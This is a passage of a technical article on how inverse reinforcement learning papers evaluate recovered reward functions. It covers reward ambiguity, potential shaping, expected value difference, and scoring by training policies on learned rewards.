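# How inverse reinforcement learning papers judge the rewards they recover

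## Recovering a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which attaches a number to each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but has to add and tune more terms for the gaps it should leave in front and behind. IRL can instead use existing recordings of people merging. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement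 learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later application in which Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, improving route quality by 16–24%.

An IRL algorithm always returns some reward function. Deciding whether that function is good is hard, because very different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

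### From reward to behaviour

Most IRL papers model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and dynamics $\tau(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It also has a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

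A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, whose return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value of a policy is its expected return. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value that any policy could achieve.

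Real agents rarely behave this cleanly, so many IRL methods assume a soft-optimal policy instead. It maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s))$, where the entropy $H$ is largest when all actions are equally likely. The solution is a formula for choice probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha)}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{soft}}$ is a Q-value that also counts future entropy bonuses. If two actions differ by 1 in soft Q-value and $\alpha = 1$, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time; at $\alpha = 0.1$ it almost never picks the worse one. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the policy becomes optimal in the ordinary sense, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches uniform random choice. Economists derived the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option, but that each option's value to them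 includes a random shock the observer cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models predict identical behaviour when the shocks are suitably scaled.

### The inverse problem

IRL takes demonstrations, which are state-action sequences from an agent called the expert, and an MDP with the reward function missing. It learns a reward that accounts for the demonstrations. To do this, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on its reward, usually that the expert is optimal or soft-optimal.

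Lack of data is only part of the difficulty, because the ambiguity described below remains even when the expert's whole policy is known. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates estimating the policy from inferring the reward. If a soft-optimal expert can get from any state to any other, counting how often it takes each action in each state eventually reveals its whole policy.

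Consider a robot in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a charger in C. It can step left, step right or stay put, and it receives 1 for every step that ends in C. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan from A is to walk right twice and stay at the charger for ever, for a return of 9. An observer sees the robot do exactly that. Many other rewards fit the observation equally well:

- Zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same, so the robot's policy is (trivially) optimal.
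- The true reward times any positive number. Paying 10 at the charger instead of 1 changes nothing the robot does.
- The true reward plus a constant. Adding 5 to every step raises every return by 50.
- Almost anything in places the robot never goes. Suppose there is a fourth cell to the left of A. Any reward for being there below 0.9 a step, including minus a million, still makes walking right the best choice.
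- Changes too small to alter the best action. Paying 0.2 for each step that ends in A makes waiting there worth 2 in total, still well short of 9.

The ambiguity can extend even to where the agent's goal is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example of a four-state MDP in which one of the expert's actions leads at random to any of three states. A high reward in any one of the three is a reasonable explanation of the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues point to a degenerate solution that is always available, a reward that gives a fixed amount whenever the agent does what the expert does and nothing otherwise. This reward fits an optimal expert perfectly but does not explain why the expert acts as it does.

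Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise the whole family for optimal experts. Choose any number $\psi(s)$ for each state to serve as its new value. Then choose any reward $R_2$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. The optimal policies stay the same. The inequality says nothing about how much worse the other actions must be, which is why optimal behaviour carries so little information about the strength of a preference.

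This result assumes that the observer learns *every* optimal action in each state. The all-zero reward is then ruled out, since it would make all actions optimal. If the expert always picks the same action from several equally good ones, the observer may be unable to recover even the full set of optimal policies. The feasible reward set contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and some theorists aim to estimate this whole set.

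### Potential shaping

One further change to the reward deserves separate treatment, because it survives even when the expert's behaviour is much more informative. Give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this operation, potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short argument. Add up the discounted shaping terms along a trajectory of $T$ steps. The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel, and so does every later pair. Only the two ends of the sum survive:

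$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes as $T$ grows. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

Shaping can make a reward look bizarre without changing the best behaviour. If cells A, B and C of the corridor have potentials of 0, 10 and 20, the shaped reward is 9 for the step from A to B, 9 for the step from B to C, and −1 for every step the robot spends at the charger. The return of the walk-and-stay plan is still 9, and staying at C is still the best choice there, because stepping away gives a reward of −11. But someone who saw only the table of shaped rewards would conclude that the robot loves walking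 right and dislikes charging.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every step of a loop can carry a positive shaping reward. With a potential of −10 in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, every step adds 1 to the reward. The agent still gains no advantage by looping, because every other policy collects the same total shaping reward. This example adds the same constant to every reward, so constant shifts are a special case of shaping.

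The argument requires trajectories that never end. If episodes differ in length, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on when and in which state the agent finishes, and adding 1 to the reward at every step favours longer episodes. Jenner and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a terminal state as one that transitions to itself forever.

### What soft-optimal behaviour reveals

A soft-optimal expert reveals much more about its reward, because its choice probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another. The all-zero reward would produce uniform random choice, so any visible preference rules it out. Rescaling the reward can also be detected if $\alpha$ is known. In a one-off choice with $\alpha = 1$, doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing the better option from 73% to 88%. If $\alpha$ is unknown, doubling both the reward and $\alpha$ leaves the policy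 unchanged. A small bonus for resting in cell A now shifts the choice frequencies slightly. Since every action has some positive probability, the robot will eventually enter the fourth cell and reveal its preferences there.

Shaping remains. Kang's proof takes one line once the formula for the policy is in hand: shaping moves the soft Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and a common amount cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Cao and colleagues show that, for rewards that depend on the state and action, nothing else remains. Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy and rearranging gives

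$$R(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ is the expert's soft value function. The policy puts no constraint on $v$ at all. Any choice of $v$ yields a reward that produces exactly the observed policy, and two such rewards differ by shaping, averaged over next states.

Counting unknowns also shows that the reward is not unique. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward values to find. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, 300 in all, which leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

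When the reward can also depend on the next state, Skalse and Abate find another ambiguity. If a step lands in either of two cells with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one cell and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for both. Rewards on transitions that cannot happen can also take any value.

These results assume unlimited data. At $\alpha = 1$, a soft-optimal agent takes an action that is worse by 10 about once for every 22,000 times it takes the better one, so a realistic set of demonstrations will provide little information about how bad that action is. Econometricians usually remove the remaining ambiguity by convention, treating the reward of one "anchor" action in each state as known. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same preferences under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determines the reward up to an additive constant.

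### Two reasons to want the reward

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Ng and Russell named two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir measure error by the distance between the true and learned rewards, $\|R - \hat R\|$, when the goal is to know the reward, and by the loss $\|V^*(R) - V^{\pi}(R)\|$ when the goal is good behaviour. This loss is the value that the resulting policy $\pi$ gives up under the true reward.

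The shaped corridor reward works well for producing good behaviour, because a robot that plans with it acts exactly like the expert. But its numbers, which include a penalty for sitting at the charger, are a poor guide to the expert's likes and dislikes. The all-zero reward is consistent with the demonstrations but fails for both purposes, because a robot that plans with it has no reason to go anywhere.

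Skalse and Abate show that if the expert is soft-optimal, every reward that fits its policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. They also show that if the expert is optimal, the rewards that fit its policy have the same best policies but, except in a few marginal cases, can rank all the others differently. Both guarantees hold only in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations.

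People who want to understand an agent often care about how it would behave in environments other than the one they observed. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists estimated Danish car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under a very high tax on new cars, to predict what buyers would do under a lower tax. The tax had varied little in the past, so a model that merely reproduced current behaviour would have been of little use.

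### The synthetic test

With human demonstrations nobody has the true reward to compare against. Researchers therefore do much of their scoring on artificial problems, with a procedure that varies little between papers:

1. Choose an MDP and a true reward.
2. Compute an expert policy for that reward and record demonstrations from it.
3. Hide the reward and give the algorithm the demonstrations, usually along with the dynamics.
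4. Score the learned reward, using the hidden one as the answer key.

In an early experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts, one that stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy and one that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policy loss was lower.

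Using imperfect experts was a good choice. Human behaviour differs measurably from what the standard models generate, and this mismatch is one of the main reasons IRL can fail in practice. A test does not cover this failure when its simulated expert follows exactly the behavioural model that the algorithm assumes. A good synthetic score is therefore closer to a necessary condition than to evidence that a method will recover what people want.

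Researchers score recovered rewards in five main ways. To compute expected value difference, they plan exactly with the learned reward and measure how much value the resulting policy loses under the true one. In larger problems, where exact planning is impractical, they train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. Transfer tests do the same in an environment with different dynamics. Direct comparison measures the distance between the learned and true reward functions without using a policy, ideally ignoring differences that don't change which policies are optimal, such as potential-based shaping. Action agreement, the only one of the five that never needs the true reward, measures how well the learned reward predicts the expert's choices.

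## Expected value difference: the value lost by planning with the learned reward

Expected value difference (EVD) requires a known true reward and an environment small enough to solve exactly.

### The computation

Write $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, counted in reward $R$. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the true reward $R$, and $\hat\pi$ an optimal policy for the learned reward $\hat R$. If the agent's starting state comes from a distribution $\mu$, then

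$$\text{EVD} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}\left[V_R^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V_R^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\right].$$

Both terms count true reward. The learned reward affects the score only through the policy it produces. The computation has four steps:

1. Solve the MDP for the learned reward. The usual method, value iteration, starts from a guess at the value of every state. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the best available immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, until the numbers settle.
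2. In each state, pick the action with the highest Q-value. This gives $\hat\pi$.
3. Find the true value of $\hat\pi$. The values of a fixed policy satisfy one linear equation per state, so a computer can solve for them directly.
4. Do the same for an optimal policy of the true reward, and subtract.

A 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 states and so 1,024 equations, which a laptop can easily solve. Computing the score doesn't require training an agent, so errors from a training algorithm don't affect it.

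In the corridor with the charger in C, the optimal values of cells A, B and C at $\gamma=0.9$ are 9, 10 and 10. Suppose an IRL algorithm learns the correct reward for the charger but also assigns 0.95 to every step that ends in A. Under this learned reward, waiting in A forever is worth 9.5 and walking to the charger is worth 9, so a robot in A stays there. In B it still moves to the charger, and in C it stays at the charger. The true values of its policy are therefore 0, 10 and 10. EVD is 9 if the robot starts in A, 0 if it starts in B or C, and 3 if all three starts are equally likely.

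The loss of 9 builds up from a small mistake. Waiting in A for one step and then walking to the charger would lose only 0.9, but the robot repeats this mistake at every step, so the discounted total is $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds this kind of accumulated loss for tasks that last $H$ steps. If every optimal Q-value under the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the resulting policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ from any state. The policy chooses a worse action only if errors in the Q-values offset the gap between the two actions. Two errors of size $\varepsilon$ can offset a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, and this can happen at each of the $H$ steps.

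Arora and Doshi describe a close relative, inverse learning error (ILE):

$$\text{ILE} = \left\|V_R^{\pi_E} - V_R^{\hat\pi}\right\|_p,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and the norm combines the differences in all states into one number. With $p=1$ it adds up their sizes, and with $p=\infty$ it takes the largest. If the expert is optimal, no difference can be negative, and ILE with $p=1$ is simply EVD for uniformly random starts multiplied by the number of states. An imperfect expert complicates this, because a norm discards signs. A learned reward that leads to *better* behaviour than the expert's then gets an error above zero.

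### The case for scoring value

Arora and Doshi choose ILE after rejecting two other measures. The first is the distance between the two reward functions, $\|R-\hat R\|_p$. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it can change this distance without changing the optimal policy, and two rewards that differ in only a few places can lead to very different behaviour. The second is the number of states in which the learned policy and the expert's choose different actions. A wrong action in one crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing this number. ILE measures the difference in value, which is zero when the policies are the same and also when they differ but are both optimal.

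The corridor supports both objections:

| Learned reward | Largest error in any single reward | States where the robot acts optimally | EVD from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward times 10 | 9 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| True reward shaped with potentials 0, 10, 20 | 11 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| True reward plus 0.85 for ending in A | 0.85 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| True reward plus 0.95 for ending in A | 0.95 | 2 of 3 | 9 |

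Planning with either of the two rewards with the largest errors loses no value, while moving from 0.85 to 0.95 barely changes the distance but makes the robot lose its entire return. The rescaling argument applies only to a raw distance, not to one that first removes differences of scale and shaping. The adjusted distance would probably still place the last two rewards close together.

The objection to comparing policies gets stronger in larger environments. In a corridor of 20 cells, a robot that makes a mistake only in its starting cell acts optimally in 95% of states but never leaves that cell. But action matching doesn't need the true reward, whereas ILE does. Arora and Doshi accept that this limits ILE to formative evaluation, meaning tests that researchers run while developing a method.

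The final step of the argument, from behaviour to value, is the weakest. Value is a better summary of behaviour than a count of matching actions, but the step depends on the assumption that behaviour in the original environment is what we care about. Many rewards get a perfect score in that environment, including the degenerate reward for copying an optimal expert.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a theorem about soft-optimal experts. If the discount factor and dynamics are fixed, any reward that solves the paper's equations for the expert's behaviour gives the same value *differences* between policies as the true reward. The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities is one such reward. It comes from setting $v$ to zero in the formula for rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert (with $\alpha=1$). So anyone who has copied the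 expert's policy exactly already has a reward with an EVD of zero, without having worked out anything about the expert's goals. The paper concludes that recovering the true reward exactly matters only for purposes such as predicting behaviour under other dynamics or another discount factor, or interpreting the structure of the reward.

Something similar holds when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w\cdot\phi$. The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature along the policy's trajectories, and

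$$\text{EVD} = w\cdot\left(\mu(\pi^*)-\mu(\hat\pi)\right).$$

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) recall Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 conclusion that matching the expert's feature totals is enough to match its value. An algorithm can match those totals with weights very different from $w$.

### Objectworld and the highway

Later papers most directly copied the experiments of Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, GPIRL, represents the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar rewards for states with similar features and learns how much each feature matters. They compared it mainly with maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), which assumes a soft-optimal expert and a reward linear in the features, and with FIRL, which builds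 features from logical combinations of simpler ones. They also tested a version of MaxEnt that favours sparse weights, and five older methods that did consistently worse.

Their first test environment, objectworld, is a grid with randomly placed objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. The other outer colours and all inner colours are distractors.

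The algorithms receive only features of each cell. These are either the distances to the nearest object with each inner colour and each outer colour, or yes/no features that record whether each distance is below a threshold, such as 5. On a 32 by 32 grid, 2 colours give 4 distances or 128 yes/no features, and 12 colours give 24 or 768. The reward depends on only two of the distances in both cases.

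Levine and colleagues gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 example paths of 8 steps. They scored every learned reward by EVD on the grid where the demonstrations took place and on 4 other random "transfer" grids. The transfer grids had the same size and number of colours but different object positions. They repeated every test 8 times with new random environments.

With 16 or more examples, GPIRL consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen 8-step paths cover at most 128 of the grid's 1,024 cells. GPIRL also stayed accurate as the number of distractor colours rose. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more data but still did worse than GPIRL. Levine and colleagues attribute MaxEnt's losses to its inability to represent a nonlinear reward. They say FIRL's losses probably came from fitting an overly complex reward to the expert's imperfect choices.

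The highway task reveals more about EVD itself. The agent drives on a three-lane road at up to four times the speed of traffic, among cars and motorcycles that are either civilian or police. The target behaviour is to drive as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The features give the distances to the nearest vehicles of each kind, plus the agent's speed and lane. The algorithms received between 2 and 64 demonstrations of 32 steps each.

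On the training highways, with yes/no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the earlier methods, but on the transfer highways it was much better. The earlier methods had learned rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training highways but depended on the wrong features. A reader who saw only the training scores might have concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in a different environment, but this time GPIRL is the weaker method. In the paper's "binary world", every cell is red or blue at random. The reward in a cell is +1 if exactly 4 of the 9 cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood are blue and −1 if exactly 5 are. GPIRL and the paper's layered version of it both did well on the training grid, but the layered version did far better on new grids.

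The transfer columns fix part of the problem with zero scores. A table of the expert's action probabilities in each cell of one grid is useless on a grid with different objects, but a reward that depends on the right features still works there. In objectworld, though, only the objects change between grids. The chance of a step going wrong stays at 30%, so the test gives little evidence of how well a reward would work under changed dynamics.

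Levine and colleagues also collected human demonstrations of the police task. They could compute EVD for these because they had specified the behaviour, which gave them a true reward to score against. This assumes that the drivers pursued the assigned goal. GPIRL did about as well with these as with synthetic demonstrations, which is some evidence that its model of noisy behaviour suits people, at least in a simple driving game. The comparison with MaxEnt needs some care because Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expected MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available.

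### Why they scored deterministic policies

The synthetic experts in these experiments were soft-optimal, but Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by its optimal deterministic policy to make the comparison fair. Several of the competing methods were margin-based, meaning they look for a reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by some margin. These methods do not model random choice, so the size of their rewards is not meant to indicate how random the expert is. A soft-optimal policy computed from such a reward could be close to random or close to deterministic, whether or not the reward captured the task.

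A deterministic policy doesn't depend on the scale of the learned reward, so using one avoids this problem. However, EVD then doesn't measure whether the learned reward gets the strength of preferences right. The true reward multiplied by ten gets the same score as the true reward, although it would predict an expert who makes far fewer mistakes.

### Choices that move the number

**Start states.** The mistake in cell A lowers the value by 9, 3 or 0, depending on where the robot starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting states, to test whether a method can concentrate on the relevant parts of the grid, and an 8 by 8 grid where the agent may start anywhere. With two starting states, a method can score perfectly without learning anything about most of the grid.

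**Combining losses across states.** If a policy loses 0.1 in value from every starting cell of a 32 by 32 grid, the average and largest losses are both 0.1, but ILE is 102.4 with $p=1$ and 3.2 with $p=2$. Norms that add up losses grow with the size of the environment, so an ILE is hard to interpret without the value of $p$ and the number of states.

**Scale and discounting.** Multiplying the true reward by ten multiplies EVD by ten, even though the policies have not changed. The upper bound on EVD also rises with the discount factor. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, EVD can be at most 20 when $\gamma=0.9$ and at most 200 when $\gamma=0.99$.

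For this reason EVD is hard to compare between papers, even when the benchmark has the same name. Jin and colleagues' objectworld gives reward for being within 1 step of one colour and 3 steps of the other, while the original used 2 and 3. Their highway is 32 car-lengths long, compared with 64 in the main synthetic test of 2011, and their car's top speed is three times that of the traffic instead of four. The shaded bands on their plots show the standard deviation between runs, while those of Levine and colleagues show the standard error, which for 8 runs is nearly three times narrower.

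**Normalisation.** Dividing EVD by the optimal value gives the fraction of value lost, which doesn't depend on the scale of the reward but does change if a constant is added to it. The robot that waits in A loses 9 out of 9, or 100%. If the true reward is 5 higher at every step, the same behaviour loses 9 out of 59, or 15%. Dividing instead by the difference in value between the optimal policy and a random one avoids this, because the added constant cancels.

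Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, instead measured how often each method reached the expert's level and after how many iterations. They judged this by averaging the true reward along trajectories sampled from the learned policy. On a small gridworld, their method had a success rate of 70% and needed 16 iterations on average, while Bayesian IRL reached 80% but needed about 630. The success rate doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but it doesn't show how far failed attempts fell short of the expert.

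**Ties.** A learned reward may have several optimal policies with very different true values, and the formula for EVD doesn't specify which one to use. The extreme case is the all-zero reward, for which every policy is optimal. Assume that a robot stepping into a wall stays where it is. If the software breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list and that action is "right", the robot walks to the charger and stays there, so the all-zero reward gets a perfect EVD of 0. If the first action is "left", EVD from A is 9. If the software chooses at random among tied actions, EVD from A is 6.5.

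Less extreme rewards can have the same problem. A learned reward that gives exactly 0.9 for ending in A makes waiting and walking equally good, so the score is 0 or 9 depending on how the code breaks ties or on rounding error in value iteration. The bound in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by covering every policy that is optimal for the learned reward. An experimenter could similarly report the score of the worst tied policy, which would correctly give the all-zero reward a bad score.

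**Deterministic or soft-optimal policies.** A soft-optimal robot with $\alpha=1$ that plans with the true reward earns about 7.2 from A instead of 9, because it sometimes wastes time or steps away from the charger. The true reward therefore has an EVD of about 1.8 when the baseline is the deterministic optimal policy. If the baseline policy is also soft-optimal, the true reward has an EVD of zero. But a learned reward ten times too large then makes the robot almost deterministic, so it earns nearly 9 and its EVD is about −1.8, lower than the true reward's.

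### Use in 2025 and 2026

EVD remains in use where the state space is small enough for exact planning. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept most of the 2011 design, including a 32 by 32 objectworld, 30% random moves and 4 held-out layouts, but ran 16 repeats. Their method makes the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. They computed EVD for both deterministic and soft-optimal policies, and their rewards scored better than a linear reward and a neural network in both cases, including on the held-out layouts. They also tested the method on recordings of visitors walking around a museum gallery. These had no true reward from which to compute EVD, so they measured how far simulated walks strayed from the real ones.

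*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures regret on its small grids, which is the same quantity as EVD if the planning is exact. It also measures the remaining uncertainty about the reward, using the entropy of the algorithm's probability distribution over possible rewards. Using both measures is sensible because low regret gives little information about rewards in places the agent has no reason to visit.

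*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reverses the comparison, measuring how suboptimal the truly optimal behaviour is *under the learned reward*. It does this over 20 random maps of a 20 by 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, a uniformly random start and demonstrators who know about only some of the portals. The measure suits work on the feasible reward set, since a gap of zero means that the truly optimal behaviour is also optimal under the learned reward. But it can differ greatly from EVD. For the robot that waits in A, the reversed gap is only 0.5, because waiting is worth 9.5 under the learned reward and walking to the charger is worth 9. The reversed gap also shrinks if the learned reward is scaled down, and the all-zero reward always gets a perfect score, however the software breaks ties.

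## Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its return

Exact planning requires knowing the probability of every transition and having enough time to update the value of every state. Neither is possible for a robot arm pouring almonds into a cup, because its joint angles and velocities are continuous and no one has equations for how the almonds move. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) points out that most early IRL algorithms solved an MDP inside their main loop, which requires perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Scoring a reward by expected value difference also requires this knowledge.

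### From exact values to sampled returns

In such tasks researchers replace planning with reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error:

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Start a policy with random parameters and train it on the learned reward for a fixed number of steps.
3. Run the trained policy in the environment and add up the *true* reward it collects in each episode.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and average, because training runs vary.
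5. Compare the average with the return of a reference policy.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and traces it to the earliest work on IRL. The method is slow, even in simple tasks. In one of the paper's simplest, where the agent moves along a line, training a single policy for a million steps took about 16 minutes, so testing five rewards with three seeds each would take over four hours.

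The regret of the policy $\tilde\pi$ that training produces is $G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\tilde\pi)$, where $G_R(\pi)$ is the expected true return of policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In a large environment nobody knows $\pi^*$, so experimenters substitute the expert or a policy trained on the true reward. Measured regret is then negative if $\tilde\pi$ beats the substitute.

Some papers let readers work out a share of the expert's return instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the returns of an expert and of a random policy beside those of their method, AIRL. On a pendulum task the expert scores −179.6, AIRL −204.7 and the random policy −654.5. Dividing AIRL's return by the expert's gives 114%, although AIRL did worse. A more sensible share counts from the random policy:

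$$\text{share} = \frac{G_R(\tilde\pi) - G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}{G_R(\pi_E) - G_R(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

AIRL scores 95% on this measure. As with expected value difference, measuring return relative to a random policy's cancels any constant added to the reward if all episodes have the same length.

### Reward error and training error

A low return can have two causes. The learned reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or the training algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour it favours. If $\hat\pi$ is an optimal policy for the learned reward, as in the previous section, the regret splits exactly:

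$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\tilde\pi) = \underbrace{G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{G_R(\hat\pi) - G_R(\tilde\pi)}_{\text{training error}}.$$

The reward error is the expected value difference, which is the true return lost by following $\hat\pi$, the optimal policy for the learned reward, instead of the optimal policy for the true reward. The experimenter can measure only the total loss, which also includes the error from imperfect policy training, because computing $\hat\pi$ exactly is too hard.

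A control run helps separate reward error from training error. The experimenter trains another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. This run has no reward error, so all of its regret is training error. Subtracting its regret from that of the policy trained on the learned reward gives an estimate of the reward error. The unknown return of $\pi^*$ cancels, so the estimate is the control policy's return minus the return of the policy trained on the learned reward, both measured under the true reward.

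The estimate assumes that both rewards are about equally hard to train on, which can easily be false. In a corridor of 20 cells with the charger at the right-hand end, a robot that starts at the left and picks among its three actions at random needs 570 steps on average to reach the charger for the first time, and until then it learns nothing from the true reward. A shaped version of that reward, with potentials that rise steeply enough towards the charger, gives a positive reward for every step to the right. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but an algorithm will usually learn much faster from the shaped one. Fu and colleagues note that shaping can speed up learning in the environment where the reward was learned. Training on a learned reward can therefore produce a higher return than the control run even if the learned reward is no closer to what the expert wanted.

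Training error can also be negative. In the three-cell corridor, the learned reward that gives 0.95 for ending in A makes waiting there optimal, and waiting has a loss of 9. If training stops early and leaves the robot walking to the charger, the training error is −9 and the measured regret is zero.

Another check, which takes little extra work, is to compare the trained policy with the expert under the *learned* reward. If the trained policy collects less of it than the expert does, training has failed, because the expert's policy is better for that reward. If it collects more learned reward than the expert but less true reward, the learned reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, and more training is unlikely to help. The robot that waits in A is an example.

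### False negatives and false positives

Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when the reward is good but the algorithm fails to optimise it. This could easily happen in the 20-cell corridor. With episodes of 100 steps, many would end before the robot reached the charger, and an experimenter without a control run might blame the reward.

A false positive is a wrong reward that produces the right behaviour in the test environment. In one example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, so the test does not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite state. A control run cannot reveal the error either, because both policies go to A and earn the same return.

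In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found false positives in small gridworlds, using a learning method they expected to be more accurate than learning from noisy human data. In two of the gridworlds, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. But when they examined what the learned reward responded to, it was often cues that merely accompanied the goal. In one case, they described a hypothetical object that would destroy the goal. An agent following the learned reward would move towards this object and earn a true return of zero. The training environment contained no such object, so measuring returns there did not reveal the problem.

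More seeds and longer training reduce false negatives. They do nothing about false positives, which come from the choice of environment.

### Two policies for one reward

Many IRL algorithms for large problems produce a policy as a by-product, and it is tempting to report that policy's return as the score of the reward. AIRL shows how such a policy comes about. It trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given action came from the expert or from the current policy. The discriminator has a fixed form,

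$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)},$$

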